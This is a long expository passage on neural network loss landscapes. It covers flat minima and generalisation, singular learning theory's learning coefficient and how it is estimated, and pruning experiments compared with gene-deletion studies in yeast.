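Flat directions also arise when the training examples put fewer independent constraints on the weights than there are weights. Hebbar (2022), in *Information Loss --> Basin flatness*, considers a network with N weights and one output, trained on k examples. For each example, the gradient of the output is the direction in weight space along which that output changes fastest. A small step leaves all k outputs unchanged if it is perpendicular to all k gradients, so at least N − k independent directions are free. More are free if some gradients are linear combinations of others.

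According to Hebbar, when a weight change leaves the loss unchanged, it is usually because the network discards information. If two inputs produce identical values in some hidden layer, the network treats them as the same input from there on, so their gradients agree for every later weight and can differ only for earlier ones. ReLUs strengthen the effect by turning negative numbers into zeros. In the extreme case, a unit outputs zero on every training example, and its incoming weights can all change a little without affecting the training loss. A new input might still activate that unit, so changing these weights could affect the network's output on inputs outside the training set.

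Arjevani finds that the mass of near-zero eigenvalues persists even when there are far more examples than weights, so a shortage of examples can't be the whole explanation. Dependence among the gradients can still explain the flatness, and that dependence can arise without any loss of information. In the two-weight model, it comes from a symmetry. The gradient of the output on input x is (bx, ax), so the gradients for all inputs lie along the same line. A million examples therefore constrain the weights no more than one does, even though the network gives a different answer to every input.

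A commenter on the post raised a similar doubt and added that the link between the gradients and the Hessian requires a squared-error loss and a perfect fit. Hebbar also reported that in very small networks, with about 20 weights and four training examples, the number of flat directions did not predict which solution training would find.

### Do flat minima generalise better?

A network generalises if it performs well on examples outside its training set. In 1997 Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that flat minima, which they defined as large connected regions of nearly constant error, should generalise better than sharp ones. They argued that weights in a flat region can be specified less precisely, and so with less information, and that a solution with a short description is less likely to have merely memorised its training examples.

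The idea became popular twenty years later, when Nitish Keskar and colleagues reported that stochastic gradient descent tends to end in sharp minima with large batches and flatter ones with small batches, and that networks at the flatter minima did better on new data. They measured sharpness by the highest loss within a small box around the minimum. Zhang and colleagues note that later work complicated this result by finding that changing the learning rate can compensate for the effect of batch size. Many researchers nonetheless concluded that the noise in small batches steers training towards flat minima and that this is why networks generalise.

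The two-weight model is a counterexample to a simple version of this claim. The points (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) compute the same function and so generalise equally well, yet one is 50 times as sharp as the other. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues proved a general result for ReLU networks in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017). Starting from any minimum with a nonzero Hessian, rescaling one layer against the next can make the largest Hessian eigenvalue arbitrarily large without changing any prediction.

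Other definitions of flatness fail too. Keskar's measure uses the highest loss near a minimum, and a step of 0.1 from (10, 0.1) reaches (10, 0), where the network outputs zero for every input. The volume of the low-loss region doesn't work either, because in the two-weight model the region runs along the entire curve and has infinite area. Dinh and colleagues show that this volume is also infinite for every minimum of a ReLU network with one hidden layer, provided neither layer's weights are all zero. The choice of units matters as well, since recording a weight in units a tenth as large divides its curvature by 100. Dinh and colleagues did not find a similar flaw in one variant of Keskar's measure, which uses the highest loss within only a random subset of directions.

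The original argument about precision holds up better than the measures. At (1, 1), either weight can change by about 0.1 before the loss reaches 0.005, if the other is fixed. At (10, 0.1), a can change by about 1 and b by about 0.01. Each tolerance is about 10 per cent of the weight's value, so both networks take the same amount of information to write down.

Dinh and colleagues showed that sharp copies exist, but not whether training ever ends at one. Zhang and colleagues rescaled networks partway through training and found that flatness soon returned to a typical value with further training, so the objection may matter less for networks that come straight from ordinary training. But they also found that flatness predicted performance on new images much less well when they replaced plain stochastic gradient descent with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, or with Entropy-SGD,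 which is designed to seek out wide valleys in the loss. A function's share of weight space, meaning the chance that random weights would compute it, predicted performance more reliably and does not change when the weights are rescaled.

One response is to build sharpness measures that rescaling can't change. Multiplying each layer's curvature by the squared size of its weights does this in the two-weight model, where both a² × b² and b² × a² equal 1 along the whole curve. Zhang and colleagues warn that in larger networks, rescaling single units can still change such a measure. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) proposes measuring distance by how much the predictions change instead of how much the weights do. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) reports that measures of this sort have restored the association between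 sharpness and generalisation, but recommends interpreting sharpness through the complexity of the learned function rather than treating flatness as good in itself.

Another response is to compare only the flattest copy of each function. If the correct answer in the two-weight model were cx instead of x, the minima would lie on ab = c and the lowest possible value of a² + b² would be 2|c|, which depends only on the function. Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (2026), in *Flatness and Generalization*, follow this approach for networks with one hidden layer that have at least as many hidden units as training examples. The inputs are random numbers from a bell curve, and the correct answers depend on only a few directions in the input. Some weight settings fit the training data perfectly but depend on the wrong directions, so they fail on new data. However they are rescaled, they remain sharper than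 the flattest perfect fits, by a factor on the order of 100 in a ReLU network with 10,000 examples. If the correct answers also contain little noise and the network can approximate them closely, all of the flattest solutions generalise.

Whether flatness implies generalisation depends on the data. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, found cases among two-layer ReLU networks in which flatness provably implies generalisation, and others in which some of the flattest solutions fail on new data. In some of these other cases, algorithms that minimise sharpness fail too, but in the rest they still find solutions that generalise, so something besides flatness must be helping them. Vardhan and colleagues point out that Wen and colleagues' counterexample uses inputs whose coordinates are all +1 or −1, whereas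 their own inputs vary continuously. Flatness is therefore evidence about generalisation in some settings, but no general theorem identifies which ones.

### Does learning happen in the flat directions?

Directions with low curvature can matter, although some evidence seemed to suggest otherwise. In 2018 Guy Gur-Ari and colleagues found that, soon after training starts, the gradient lies almost entirely within the few directions of highest curvature. Song, Ahn and Yun (2024), in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, tested whether a network can learn using those directions alone.

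In one study, researchers trained three small networks, two on images and one on sentences, until more than 95 per cent of the gradient's length lay in the top directions, one per class. They then kept only that part of each update. The loss stopped falling, and over a long run it rose slowly. When they instead removed the top directions from every update, training went as well as before, although this discarded most of each step. The effect was not limited to the end of training, since two of the networks had only 53 and 69 per cent accuracy on their training data when the researchers changed the updates. Updates restricted to the top directions also failed to reduce the loss with momentum and with Adam.

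A toy loss shows how this can happen:

L(x, y) = ½(1000x² + y²)

The loss 500x² + 0.5y² describes a steep-sided valley whose floor slopes gently down to the minimum. At x = 0.01 and y = 0.5, the gradient is (10, 0.5), which points almost directly across the valley, but y accounts for 0.125 of the total loss of 0.175. The noise of small batches keeps knocking the weights up the sides, and most of each update brings them back down. The part of the loss due to y falls only when the weights move along the floor. Song and colleagues confirmed the role of noise by switching to the full training set at each step, after which the gradient almost immediately stopped pointing in the steep directions.

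The low-curvature directions in Song and colleagues' experiment are not exactly flat. The gradient along an exact symmetry is always zero, so gradient descent with very small steps never moves the weights that way. Song and colleagues also removed at most ten directions. If Kühn and Rosenow's count of 900 substantially curved directions is typical, hundreds of those remained available. The experiment therefore shows that the few most curved directions are not enough for learning, but not that learning happens in the hundreds of thousands that are nearly flat.

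Some directions seem to be useless for training. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) sorts directions by how strongly a small change to the initial weights along each one affects the final weights, rather than by curvature. Restricting training to about 750 directions with the largest effect, or about 1,000 with the smallest, did little harm to the final test loss. Training restricted to directions from the large group in between made no progress.

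What a network computes can also change along directions of low curvature. Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025), in *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, found that small networks often end up in long channels that look like flat minima, although the loss keeps falling extremely slowly along them. In a channel, two hidden units come to have almost the same incoming weights, while one's outgoing weight grows toward positive infinity and the other's toward negative infinity. The pair then multiplies the small difference between two nearly equal numbers by a very large factor, which approximates a derivative. At the far end of the channel, the two units together act as a new kind of unit, in which one function of the input controls how much of another gets through.

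## How many of a network's parameters does the loss effectively constrain?

One way to count constraints is to count the directions in which the loss curves. If a network has 1,000 weights and its Hessian has 900 zero eigenvalues, the loss seems to fix 100 directions and leave the rest free. This count fails for the single-weight loss w⁴. At the minimum, w = 0, the second derivative is zero, so the count is zero, even though any change to w raises the loss.

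Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe set out in a 2009 book, uses volume instead. The more tightly the loss constrains the weights, the fewer settings are almost as good as the best one. The theory measures how fast the volume of these settings shrinks as the allowed gap from the best loss narrows.

### Measuring constraint by volume

The excess loss is the loss minus its lowest nearby value, and V(ε) is the volume of weight settings whose excess loss is at most ε. For two weights a and b that each range from −1 to 1, the loss a² + b² is zero only when both weights are zero. The loss a²b² is zero whenever either weight is zero, so its minima form a cross. At the centre of the cross, every entry of the Hessian is zero, as if neither weight affected the loss.

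For a² + b², the settings within ε of the minimum form a disc of radius √ε, which covers about 0.008 per cent of the square at ε = 0.0001. For a²b², they are the settings where |ab| ≤ √ε, and they cover a fraction √ε · (1 + ln(1/√ε)) of the square. At the same ε, this is 5.6 per cent, about 700 times as much.

The table also includes the two-weight network from the previous section, whose excess loss is ½(ab − 1)². Its minima lie on the curve ab = 1, so the last column uses the square where a and b each range from 0 to 2, which the curve crosses.

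| | a² + b² | a²b² | ½(ab − 1)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the square within ε = 0.01 | 0.79% | 33% | 9.8% |
| Within ε = 0.0001 | 0.0079% | 5.6% | 0.98% |
| Within ε = 0.000001 | 0.000079% | 0.79% | 0.098% |
| λ | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| m | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Watanabe showed that the volume follows one formula as ε approaches zero, provided the loss is analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point:

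V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

Here c is a constant, λ is the learning coefficient and m is the multiplicity. Each time ε falls a hundredfold, the share in the first column also falls a hundredfold, so λ is 1. The share in the last column falls tenfold, so λ is 1/2. In the middle column λ is also 1/2, but the logarithm slows the decline. The share there falls by a factor of 5.9 and then 7.1, and this factor slowly approaches 10. The logarithm comes from the crossing. Near a point such as (0.5, 0), which has only one arm of the cross nearby, λ is still 1/2 but m is 1.

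If the loss is an ordinary bowl around a single best setting, λ is half the number of weights. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats 2λ as the effective number of dimensions. By that measure, a² + b² constrains two weights, while a²b² and the two-weight network each constrain one.

Directions with zero curvature differ in how flat they are. *Measuring Dead Directions* (Shirodkar, 2026) describes each direction by its order k, where the excess loss grows like the distance raised to the power 2k. An ordinary curved direction has k = 1 and contributes 1/2 to λ. The loss w⁴ has k = 2 and contributes 1/4, half as much. Contributions from independent directions add up, so a² + b⁴ has a λ of 3/4. Where sets of minima cross, as they do for a²b⁴, only the smallest contribution counts, so λ is 1/4. The Hessian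 shows which directions have k = 1 but not the order of the others.

*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) describes λ as the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights each time the permitted error halves. It also proves that λ stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of coordinates, which avoids the problem that Dinh and colleagues found with sharpness. Curvature affects only the constant c, so the two-weight network has the same λ at (1, 1) as at (10, 0.1), although the loss is 50 times as sharp at the second point.

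### What λ predicts for Bayesian learning

Bayesian learning keeps a probability distribution over all settings of the weights instead of picking one. The starting distribution is the prior. After n examples, it multiplies each setting's probability by e^(−nL), where L is that setting's average loss, and rescales the results so they add up to one. The new distribution is the posterior.

An excess loss of 1/n divides a setting's probability by e, and a much larger excess leaves it with almost none. The posterior therefore keeps roughly the settings within 1/n of the best, whose volume is proportional to n^(−λ) · (log n)^(m−1). Minus the logarithm of the total probability, before rescaling, is the free energy:

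F ≈ nL + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n

Here L is the loss at the best setting. A region of weight space with lower free energy receives more of the posterior. Suppose region A's loss is 0.01 lower than region B's, but its λ is 5 higher. A's better fit lowers its free energy by 0.01n relative to B's, and its tighter constraints raise it by 5 log n. If we ignore smaller terms, B has more of the posterior up to about 4,200 examples, and A has more after that. If the two losses are equal, the advantage of the region with the lower λ grows with the number of examples.

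The same number also determines how well the posterior generalises. As Levine (2026) explains in *Math for AI Safety*, its average prediction has an expected error of about λ/n on new data from the same source. The theorem requires that some setting of the weights matches the true source of the data exactly, that the examples are independent and that the loss is analytic. ReLU networks can fail the last condition because each unit has a kink.

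### Weak constraints and the choice of tolerance

The learning coefficient describes the limit as ε approaches zero, where a direction with a curvature of one millionth counts as much as one with a curvature of a million. In *Dead Directions*, Shirodkar (2026) calls the first kind "sloppy" and distinguishes it from a dead direction, along which the curvature is zero at the minimum.

For example, the loss a² + 0.000001b² has λ = 1. But when ε falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the share of the square where the loss is within ε of its minimum drops only tenfold, as if λ were 1/2, because b barely changes the loss anywhere in the square. The share depends noticeably on b only once ε falls below about one millionth.

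Trained networks have many sloppy directions, along which the loss curves only slightly. Kühn and Rosenow's linear network had 460 weights and 60 curved directions, which gives a λ of 30. In the ReLU version, only the 20 rescaling directions had exactly zero curvature, which leaves 440 curved directions and a λ of 220. This jump in λ happens as soon as the units are even slightly nonlinear, although the loss hardly changes at any practical tolerance.

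In Bayesian learning, the number of examples determines how small an effect on the loss can be and still constrain the weights, just as the effective population size, Ne, determines how small a mutation's effect on fitness can be and still be subject to effective selection. A claim about how many weights the loss constrains therefore needs a stated tolerance or amount of data.

### Estimating λ near a trained network

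Few networks have a known λ. The general method for finding it exactly, a technique from algebraic geometry that untangles crossings and other singular points, is impractical for a typical network. Cullen and colleagues derived a formula for networks with one hidden layer whose units square the weighted sum of their inputs. Each hidden unit adds one fewer constraint than it has weights, because its incoming and outgoing weights can trade off against each other. The number of different functions the network can represent limits the total number of constraints.

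With 10 inputs and 5 outputs, each hidden unit has 15 weights and adds 14 constraints, up to a total of 275. The loss effectively constrains 112 of the 120 weights in a network with 8 hidden units, but only 275 of the 750 weights in a network with 50. The formula assumes a solution with no special structure, and λ can be lower if some units are duplicates or inactive.

For other networks, Lau and colleagues estimate the local learning coefficient, which is λ for the neighbourhood of the solution that training found. Starting from the trained weights w*, they take many small steps, each combining three things. The first is a gradient step on a random batch, the second is a little random noise, and the third is a pull back towards w*. This procedure, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, should visit weight settings with probability proportional to

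exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)·|w − w*|²)

where γ sets the strength of the pull and β, which the theory sets to 1/log n, controls how strongly the loss confines the samples. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of the samples − loss at w*)

A single direction with curvature h shows why this works. If the pull is weak, the samples spread out until the average excess loss is 1/(2nβ), whatever the value of h, because they spread far along a shallow direction and stay close on a steep one. Multiplying by nβ gives 1/2. A flat direction adds nothing, and a direction of order k, where the loss grows as the 2k-th power of distance, adds 1/(2k).

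Lau and colleagues found the estimator accurate on linear networks with up to 100 million weights, where the true value is known from theory. They also trained ResNet18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all gave lower estimates and better accuracy on new images, even though training loss fell almost to zero in most runs.

The estimator assumes that w* is a minimum, which is often false partway through training. On a slope, the samples drift downhill and their average loss can fall below the loss at w*, which makes the estimate negative. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (Cai, 2026) analyzes a perfectly straight slope, where the usual estimate is negative and an alternative based on the variance of the loss is positive by the same amount. Both values depend on the steepness of the slope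 and the strength of the pull toward w*, not on λ.

Random batches also add noise to the alternative measure. Cai trained small networks on handwritten digits and found that, at one checkpoint, 77.5 per cent of the measured variance came from evaluating the loss on different batches. After Cai subtracted this noise, the measure dipped midway through training and then rose again in all five runs. Without the correction, it fell over the later part of every run.

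*From Global to Local* (2025) compares samplers on several kinds of network and reports that, if the step size is too large, the standard one might return plausible but inaccurate estimates with no obvious warning. A variant that adapts the step size for each weight gave steadier results, and its failures were easy to notice because it returned invalid numbers.

### Compression as a check on the estimates

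If the loss constrains a network loosely, we should be able to store its weights with less precision. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem based on this idea and tests it on language models.

The theorem concerns sending n examples to a receiver who knows the network's architecture. The sender first transmits the weights, rounded to some precision, and then the examples, in a code based on the network's predictions. Finer rounding lengthens the first part of the message but shortens the second. Urdshals and colleagues prove that some code of this kind exceeds the ideal length by only λ log n − (m − 1) log log n, plus a bounded term. In an ordinary model, whose loss is bowl-shaped around its minimum, the excess would be half the number of weights times log n.

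They also give a less formal argument about rounding. Suppose that every weight must lie on a grid. To keep the excess loss below ε, a cell of the grid should fit inside the region of near-best settings, whose volume shrinks as ε^λ. For a network with d weights, the number of bits needed per weight is then about

(λ/d) · log₂(1/ε)

To test this, Urdshals and colleagues used the Pythia language models, which were all trained on the same text in the same order. They took models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, at checkpoints from step 2,000 to step 90,000 of training. At each checkpoint they estimated λ and rounded the weights to fewer and fewer levels until the loss had risen by 0.5. In every model, the number of levels needed rose with the estimate, and the relationship was close to linear over a large part of training, with an R² of at least 0.98.

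Other ways of damaging the weights gave less consistent results. Replacing weight matrices with products of smaller ones mostly did more harm at checkpoints with higher λ estimates, but in the largest model the relationship levelled off late in training. Random noise in proportion to each weight behaved as expected, while noise of the same size for every weight gave mixed results. Removing attention heads produced loss curves too jagged to compare with λ.

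The rounding result is good evidence that the estimates put the checkpoints of one model in a sensible order. It is weaker evidence that λ explains compressibility, because both quantities rise during training. Urdshals and colleagues found a similar curve by plotting the rounding threshold against the training step alone, so any other quantity that grew steadily might have fitted about as well. The straight-line fits also leave out some checkpoints.

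The estimates cannot be right as absolute values. They were in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of weights. With an estimate of 500 for the largest model and a permitted rise of 0.5, the formula gives less than a ten-millionth of a bit per weight, but even storing each weight as one of two values takes one bit. A rise of 0.5 is also much larger than the tiny ε that the theory assumes.

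The sampling settings may explain part of the shortfall. Urdshals and colleagues replaced the theoretical value of β, which was too small for stable sampling, and set nβ to 30 and the pull γ to 300. For a quadratic loss, a direction with curvature h then contributes

½ · 30h / (30h + 300)

instead of 1/2. A curvature of 10 gives half the full contribution, and a curvature of 0.1 gives about one per cent of it. The sampler also took only 100 or 200 steps per run, too few to explore billions of dimensions. Even so, one estimate for the largest model took about 3.5 hours on a high-end graphics processor. Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge the problem and compare estimates only within a single model, with the same settings throughout.

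There is therefore no estimate of the constrained share of a large network's parameters as well established as the estimate that roughly a tenth of the human genome is constrained. The theory also assumes that examples are independent, which is not true of ordinary text. For initial training, researchers can avoid this problem by treating each stretch of text the model reads at once as a single example, but Urdshals and colleagues say their framework does not yet cover fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

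### Does gradient descent follow the theory?

The free-energy formula describes a posterior spread over all of weight space, whereas gradient descent produces a single point. Levine calls it "a central open question" whether the theory predicts which solution gradient descent finds. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes the theory as verified for Bayesian learning in small models and only "conjecturally related" to the stages seen in ordinary training.

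*Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) identifies one way the weights found by training can differ from the Bayesian posterior. When training includes a little random noise, the result depends on the order of two limits. If training time goes to infinity first and the noise then goes to zero, the weights end up distributed like the posterior. If the noise goes to zero first, training can stay stuck in a poor local minimum however long it runs. Ordinary gradient descent is closer to the second case.

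Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, gives the best theoretical reason to expect some agreement. He studied gradient descent with added random noise, in the limit of very small learning rates, once the weights have already reached zero loss. The loss a²b² shows the mechanism. Suppose that the weights are at some point on the arm where b = 0. Noise keeps pushing b a little way off zero, which raises the loss, and the gradient then pushes back on both weights. If β now stands for the inverse of the learning rate, the average of b² settles at 1/(2βa²), and the average push on a is

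−2βa · 1/(2βa²) = −1/a

The push is always towards the centre of the cross, and it grows without limit as a approaches zero. The weights eventually reach the centre, where m is 2, and stay there. For a⁴b², the same mechanism moves them from the arm b = 0, where λ is 1/2, to the arm a = 0, where λ is 1/4, and they then keep moving along the second arm. The loss stays close to zero throughout, so the movement towards less constrained solutions comes from the noise.

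Larsson's result does not yet cover real training. It requires an analytic loss and noise of equal strength in every direction, but the noise in stochastic gradient descent comes from differences between examples and vanishes wherever the network fits every example exactly. He derived what the long-run behaviour should be but did not prove that training converges to it. His result also concerns the loss on a fixed training set, whereas Watanabe's theory concerns the expected loss over the distribution the data come from.

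Cullen and colleagues found some experimental support in grokking, where a network first memorises its training examples and only much later starts to answer new ones correctly. For networks trained to add numbers that wrap around like hours on a clock, their formulas give the memorising solution a higher λ than the generalising one, and estimates of λ during training tracked the onset of generalisation. In their account, λ determines which solution the posterior favours, but the dynamics of training determine when, if ever, the weights reach it.

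The objection matters less if λ serves only as a description. Researchers now often apply the theory to the neighbourhood of a checkpoint, which *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) calls its "local Bayesian model". This use does not assume that training was Bayesian, because how much the loss rises around a point does not depend on how the weights got there. But using λ to predict where training will end up requires that assumption, which nobody has yet justified for ordinary networks.

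### What λ does not measure

The learning coefficient λ measures how strongly the loss constrains a network's weights, and networks that compute very different functions can have equally constrained weights. For example, a two-weight network trained to return x and another trained to return −x both have a λ of 1/2.

It also counts both silent and untested changes as free. Two networks could therefore have the same loss and λ while one has much more hidden variation in its behaviour on new inputs. Levine points out that the theory doesn't guarantee that the solution with the lowest λ has learned the intended behaviour. A shortcut that works on the training distribution could have a lower λ, and the posterior would then favour it.

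It is also unknown whether a low λ goes with a mechanism that people can understand. Networks trained on clock arithmetic often solve it with sine and cosine waves, a method researchers can read from the weights. Levine lists as an open problem whether, in a wide enough network of a certain form, every exact solution with the lowest λ must use such waves. The smallest case is a network with nine hidden units that adds numbers modulo 5.

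Other measurements recover some detail that a single number leaves out. Shirodkar's *Measuring Dead Directions* examines one direction at a time and estimates its order from how quickly the network's predictions become sensitive to changes along it. This separates symmetries, where the sensitivity stays at zero, from directions that appear because a hidden unit has stopped contributing. The method works only where such a direction has already formed, and each type of layer needs its own way of finding it.

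Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, use the same kind of sampling around a trained network as the λ estimator, but record the loss on each example separately. If two examples tend to get worse under the same weight changes, the network probably relies on the same weights for both. They trained a small Transformer on addition and division modulo 97 and compared 10,000 inputs. Losses on addition problems were almost unrelated to losses on division problems, while losses within each task were much more strongly related. We would expect this if the network used separate weights for the two tasks, but Adam and colleagues did not work out the mechanisms to confirm it.

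## How much of a genome or a network can be changed or removed before it fails?

The most direct way to find out what an objective constrains is to change or remove parts and measure the damage. Biologists have deleted almost every gene in yeast, one at a time, and engineers routinely remove parts of trained networks so that they need less computation. In both cases, a large share of the parts can be removed with little visible harm. It is less clear whether those parts were ever unconstrained.

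### Changing one gene a little

Biologists measure the effects of many small changes at once with a method called deep mutational scanning. They make thousands of versions of a gene, usually with one change each, and put them into cells whose growth depends on that gene. They grow the cells together and sequence the mixture at the start and at the end. If the ratio of a variant to the original sequence goes from r₀ to r_t over t generations, the variant's fitness differs from the original's by

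s = ln(r_t / r₀) / t

per generation. A variant whose ratio halves in ten generations has an s of −0.07, so its carriers fall behind by about 7 per cent each generation.

The share of changes that a gene tolerates depends on what researchers count as tolerated. In the yeast experiments by Shen and colleagues, three quarters of synonymous mutations measurably slowed growth. Researchers who test only whether a protein still works usually find that it tolerates more changes. Bloom, Lu and colleagues (2007), in *Evolution favors protein mutational robustness in sufficiently large populations*, made 435 random mutants of a cytochrome P450 enzyme, with an average of 1.5 letter changes each. They counted a mutant as working if it kept at least 75 per cent of the original's total activity, and 48 per cent did.

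Some of those mutants had no changes and others had several. If the number of changes follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1.5 and each change acts independently, the share of mutants that still work is e^(−1.5(1 − q)), where q is the share of single changes that the enzyme tolerates. That gives a q of about one half. A quarter of the changes were synonymous, so if those were all harmless, the enzyme tolerated about a third of the rest.

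The fraction of mutations an enzyme tolerates depends on its starting sequence. Bloom and colleagues evolved copies of the enzyme in the laboratory in populations of different sizes, all held to the same standard of activity. At the end, 50 per cent of new mutants still worked in the large population, compared with 39 per cent in the populations of size one. The more tolerant enzymes were also more stable. An enzyme needs only a minimum of stability to work, and any extra lets it tolerate mutations that make it less stable, so whether a mutation does harm depends on which mutations are already there.

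Changes that are harmless one at a time can also cause failure together. After 15 generations, the enzymes in the large population had an average of ten letter changes and still met the standard. If half of all single changes are tolerable and their effects are independent, an enzyme given ten random changes at once would still work about once in a thousand tries. The population accumulated an average of ten changes because the experimenters discarded the failures in every generation.

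### Deleting whole genes

A consortium of laboratories deleted the predicted genes of budding yeast one at a time, replacing each with a marker sequence. About 5,000 of these deletions left the cells able to grow and about 1,000 did not, according to the review *Phenomics approaches to understand genetic networks and gene function in yeast*. A yeast cell in rich laboratory medium can therefore lose any one of about five sixths of its genes and still grow.

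Most of those genes turned out to matter under other conditions. In *The chemical genomic portrait of yeast* (2008), Hillenmeyer and colleagues ran 1,144 growth tests on the deletion strains with various chemicals and stresses, and found that 97 per cent of the deletions affected growth in at least one test. *Broad functional profiling of fission yeast proteins using phenomics and machine learning*, a later survey of a distantly related yeast, reports effects for 3,492 of 3,506 deletions, or 99.6 per cent, across 129 conditions.

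The fission yeast survey counted any growth difference of at least 10 per cent as an effect, with only four repeats per condition and no significance test. With 129 conditions, an error rate of 1 per cent would give nearly three quarters of the mutants at least one false effect. That error rate cannot explain the whole result, because the average mutant had about 30 effects. In nearly half of the effects the mutant grew faster, so some of these genes slow growth in conditions where the cell does not need them.

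Individual conditions affected between 118 and 2,761 of the mutants. A laboratory that tested only one condition could therefore have concluded that anywhere from 21 to 97 per cent of these genes were dispensable. For example, the gene *PDR5* encodes a pump that removes drugs from the cell. *The impact of the genetic background on gene deletion phenotypes* examined four yeast strains, and in all of them the effect of deleting *PDR5* depended on whether the drug cycloheximide was present.

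Biologists call a deletion neutral when it has no effect on a particular measurement under particular conditions. *Predicting complex phenotype–genotype interactions to enable yeast engineering* describes deletions that leave growth unchanged but detectably alter the cell's metabolism. Many deletions called neutral have not been tested for other effects.

### Pruning a trained network

Researchers have pruned neural networks since the 1980s. In *Optimal Brain Damage* (1989), Yann LeCun, John Denker and Sara Solla used the curvature of the loss to estimate how much removing a weight would raise it. At a minimum of the loss, setting a weight w to zero along a direction with curvature h raises the loss by about ½hw², so removing a weight does the least damage when the weight is small, the curvature is low, or both. In 2019, Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin found that small image networks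 contain "winning tickets", subnetworks with less than a fifth of the weights that can match the full network when trained alone from their original starting values.

Most current work prunes large language models after training. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models*, removed whole attention heads, which pass information between positions in a text, and hidden units, which process each position separately. They kept the original weights fixed and multiplied each component's output by an adjustable number. They then trained these multipliers to keep the loss low, while a penalty pushed a chosen share of them to zero.

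The table gives their results for the Qwen3 family of language models. The average covers nine multiple-choice tests, including MathQA, a set of math word problems.

| Model (weights) | Average: unpruned | 20% pruned | 50% pruned | MathQA: unpruned | 20% pruned | 50% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion | 72.1 | 71.1 | 66.5 | 58.3 | 52.3 | 37.8 |
| 14 billion | 71.6 | 70.7 | 58.5 | 56.9 | 50.3 | 28.4 |
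| 8 billion | 68.0 | 65.9 | 51.8 | 49.5 | 42.8 | 24.3 |
| 4 billion | 65.4 | 63.0 | 47.6 | 46.5 | 38.4 | 23.3 |

Larger models tolerated pruning better. With half its components removed, the largest model lost 6 points on average, while the smallest lost 18. At 20 per cent pruning, the largest model's average score fell by only one point because its scores on four tests rose, but its MathQA score fell by six. Its predictions of ordinary text also improved slightly. At 50 per cent pruning, the two smallest models scored close to 20 per cent on MathQA, which is what guessing would score.

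How much of a network looks removable also depends on the pruning method. *Prune, Update and Trim* (Coello de Portugal Mecke, Hanika and Schmidt-Thieme, 2026) compared six methods on the same 32-billion-weight model. Before pruning, the model had a perplexity of 7.6 on a set of Wikipedia articles. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. At 50 per cent pruning, the paper's own method gave 15.2 and an older one gave 39. Two methods that remove whole layers gave infinite perplexity, and another ran out of memory.

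The method from Coello de Portugal Mecke and colleagues does well partly because it recalculates the surviving weights after each cut to keep each layer's output as close as possible to the original. They also say it can remove 95 per cent of a model's weights, but the resulting model had a perplexity of 2,714, which makes it useless for writing text.

### Where pruned models break down

In *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026) tested how many hidden units they could remove from models specialised for mathematical reasoning and for writing code before the models collapsed. They scored each unit by how much more active it was on the model's own task than on general questions and small talk, then removed 5 to 35 per cent of the units in every layer, starting with the lowest scores.

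The estimated threshold is 15 to 20 per cent of units removed. The clearest sign is that pruned models can no longer finish their answers. The 7-billion-weight mathematics model got stuck in a loop or failed to stop on 0.5 per cent of problems before pruning, 17 per cent with 15 per cent of its units removed, and almost all with 30 per cent removed. Often it had already given the right answer.

The same model's accuracy fell gradually from 94 to 83 per cent as pruning reached 25 per cent, then dropped to 69 per cent at the next step. The smaller coding model, with 1.5 billion weights, lost a quarter of its score after only 5 per cent pruning. These results do not show one pruning threshold at which accuracy fails, and each figure comes from a single run.

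The effect of pruning depends heavily on which units are removed. Removing the 10 per cent of units with the lowest scores lowered the larger mathematics model's performance by 2 points, while removing roughly the 10 per cent with the highest scores destroyed it. At every level of pruning, removing random units did more harm than removing the lowest-scoring ones. A network can lose one tenth of its units with little harm and still depend entirely on another tenth, much as yeast can survive losing most of its genes one at a time but dies if it loses any one of a thousand others.

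Further training restored much of the lost performance. At 35 per cent pruning, it raised the larger mathematics model's score from 58 to 74 per cent and the smaller one's from 22 to 51 per cent. This is weak evidence that the ability survived pruning, because the models could have relearned it from the extra training, which used thousands of problems of the same kind as the test.

### Random changes to every weight

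Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added a little random noise to every weight of trained language models, whereas pruning removes selected parts. They tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights and counted how often the noise improved accuracy on a task by a given margin. It almost never did in small models, but the share of helpful changes rose steadily with size, and the largest models had many nearby weight settings that did better than the trained one.

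Few of those settings were better on every task. Gan and Isola tested 500 noisy copies on seven tasks, including arithmetic, coding and chemistry, and found that copies that improved on one task tended to get worse at others. They attribute this to training on the average loss over many kinds of text, which can put the weights at a minimum of that average without putting them at a minimum for any single task. In a small demonstration, noisy copies of a network trained to continue several types of curve continued the same straight line in many different ways. After training on straight lines alone, the copies all made nearly the same predictions.

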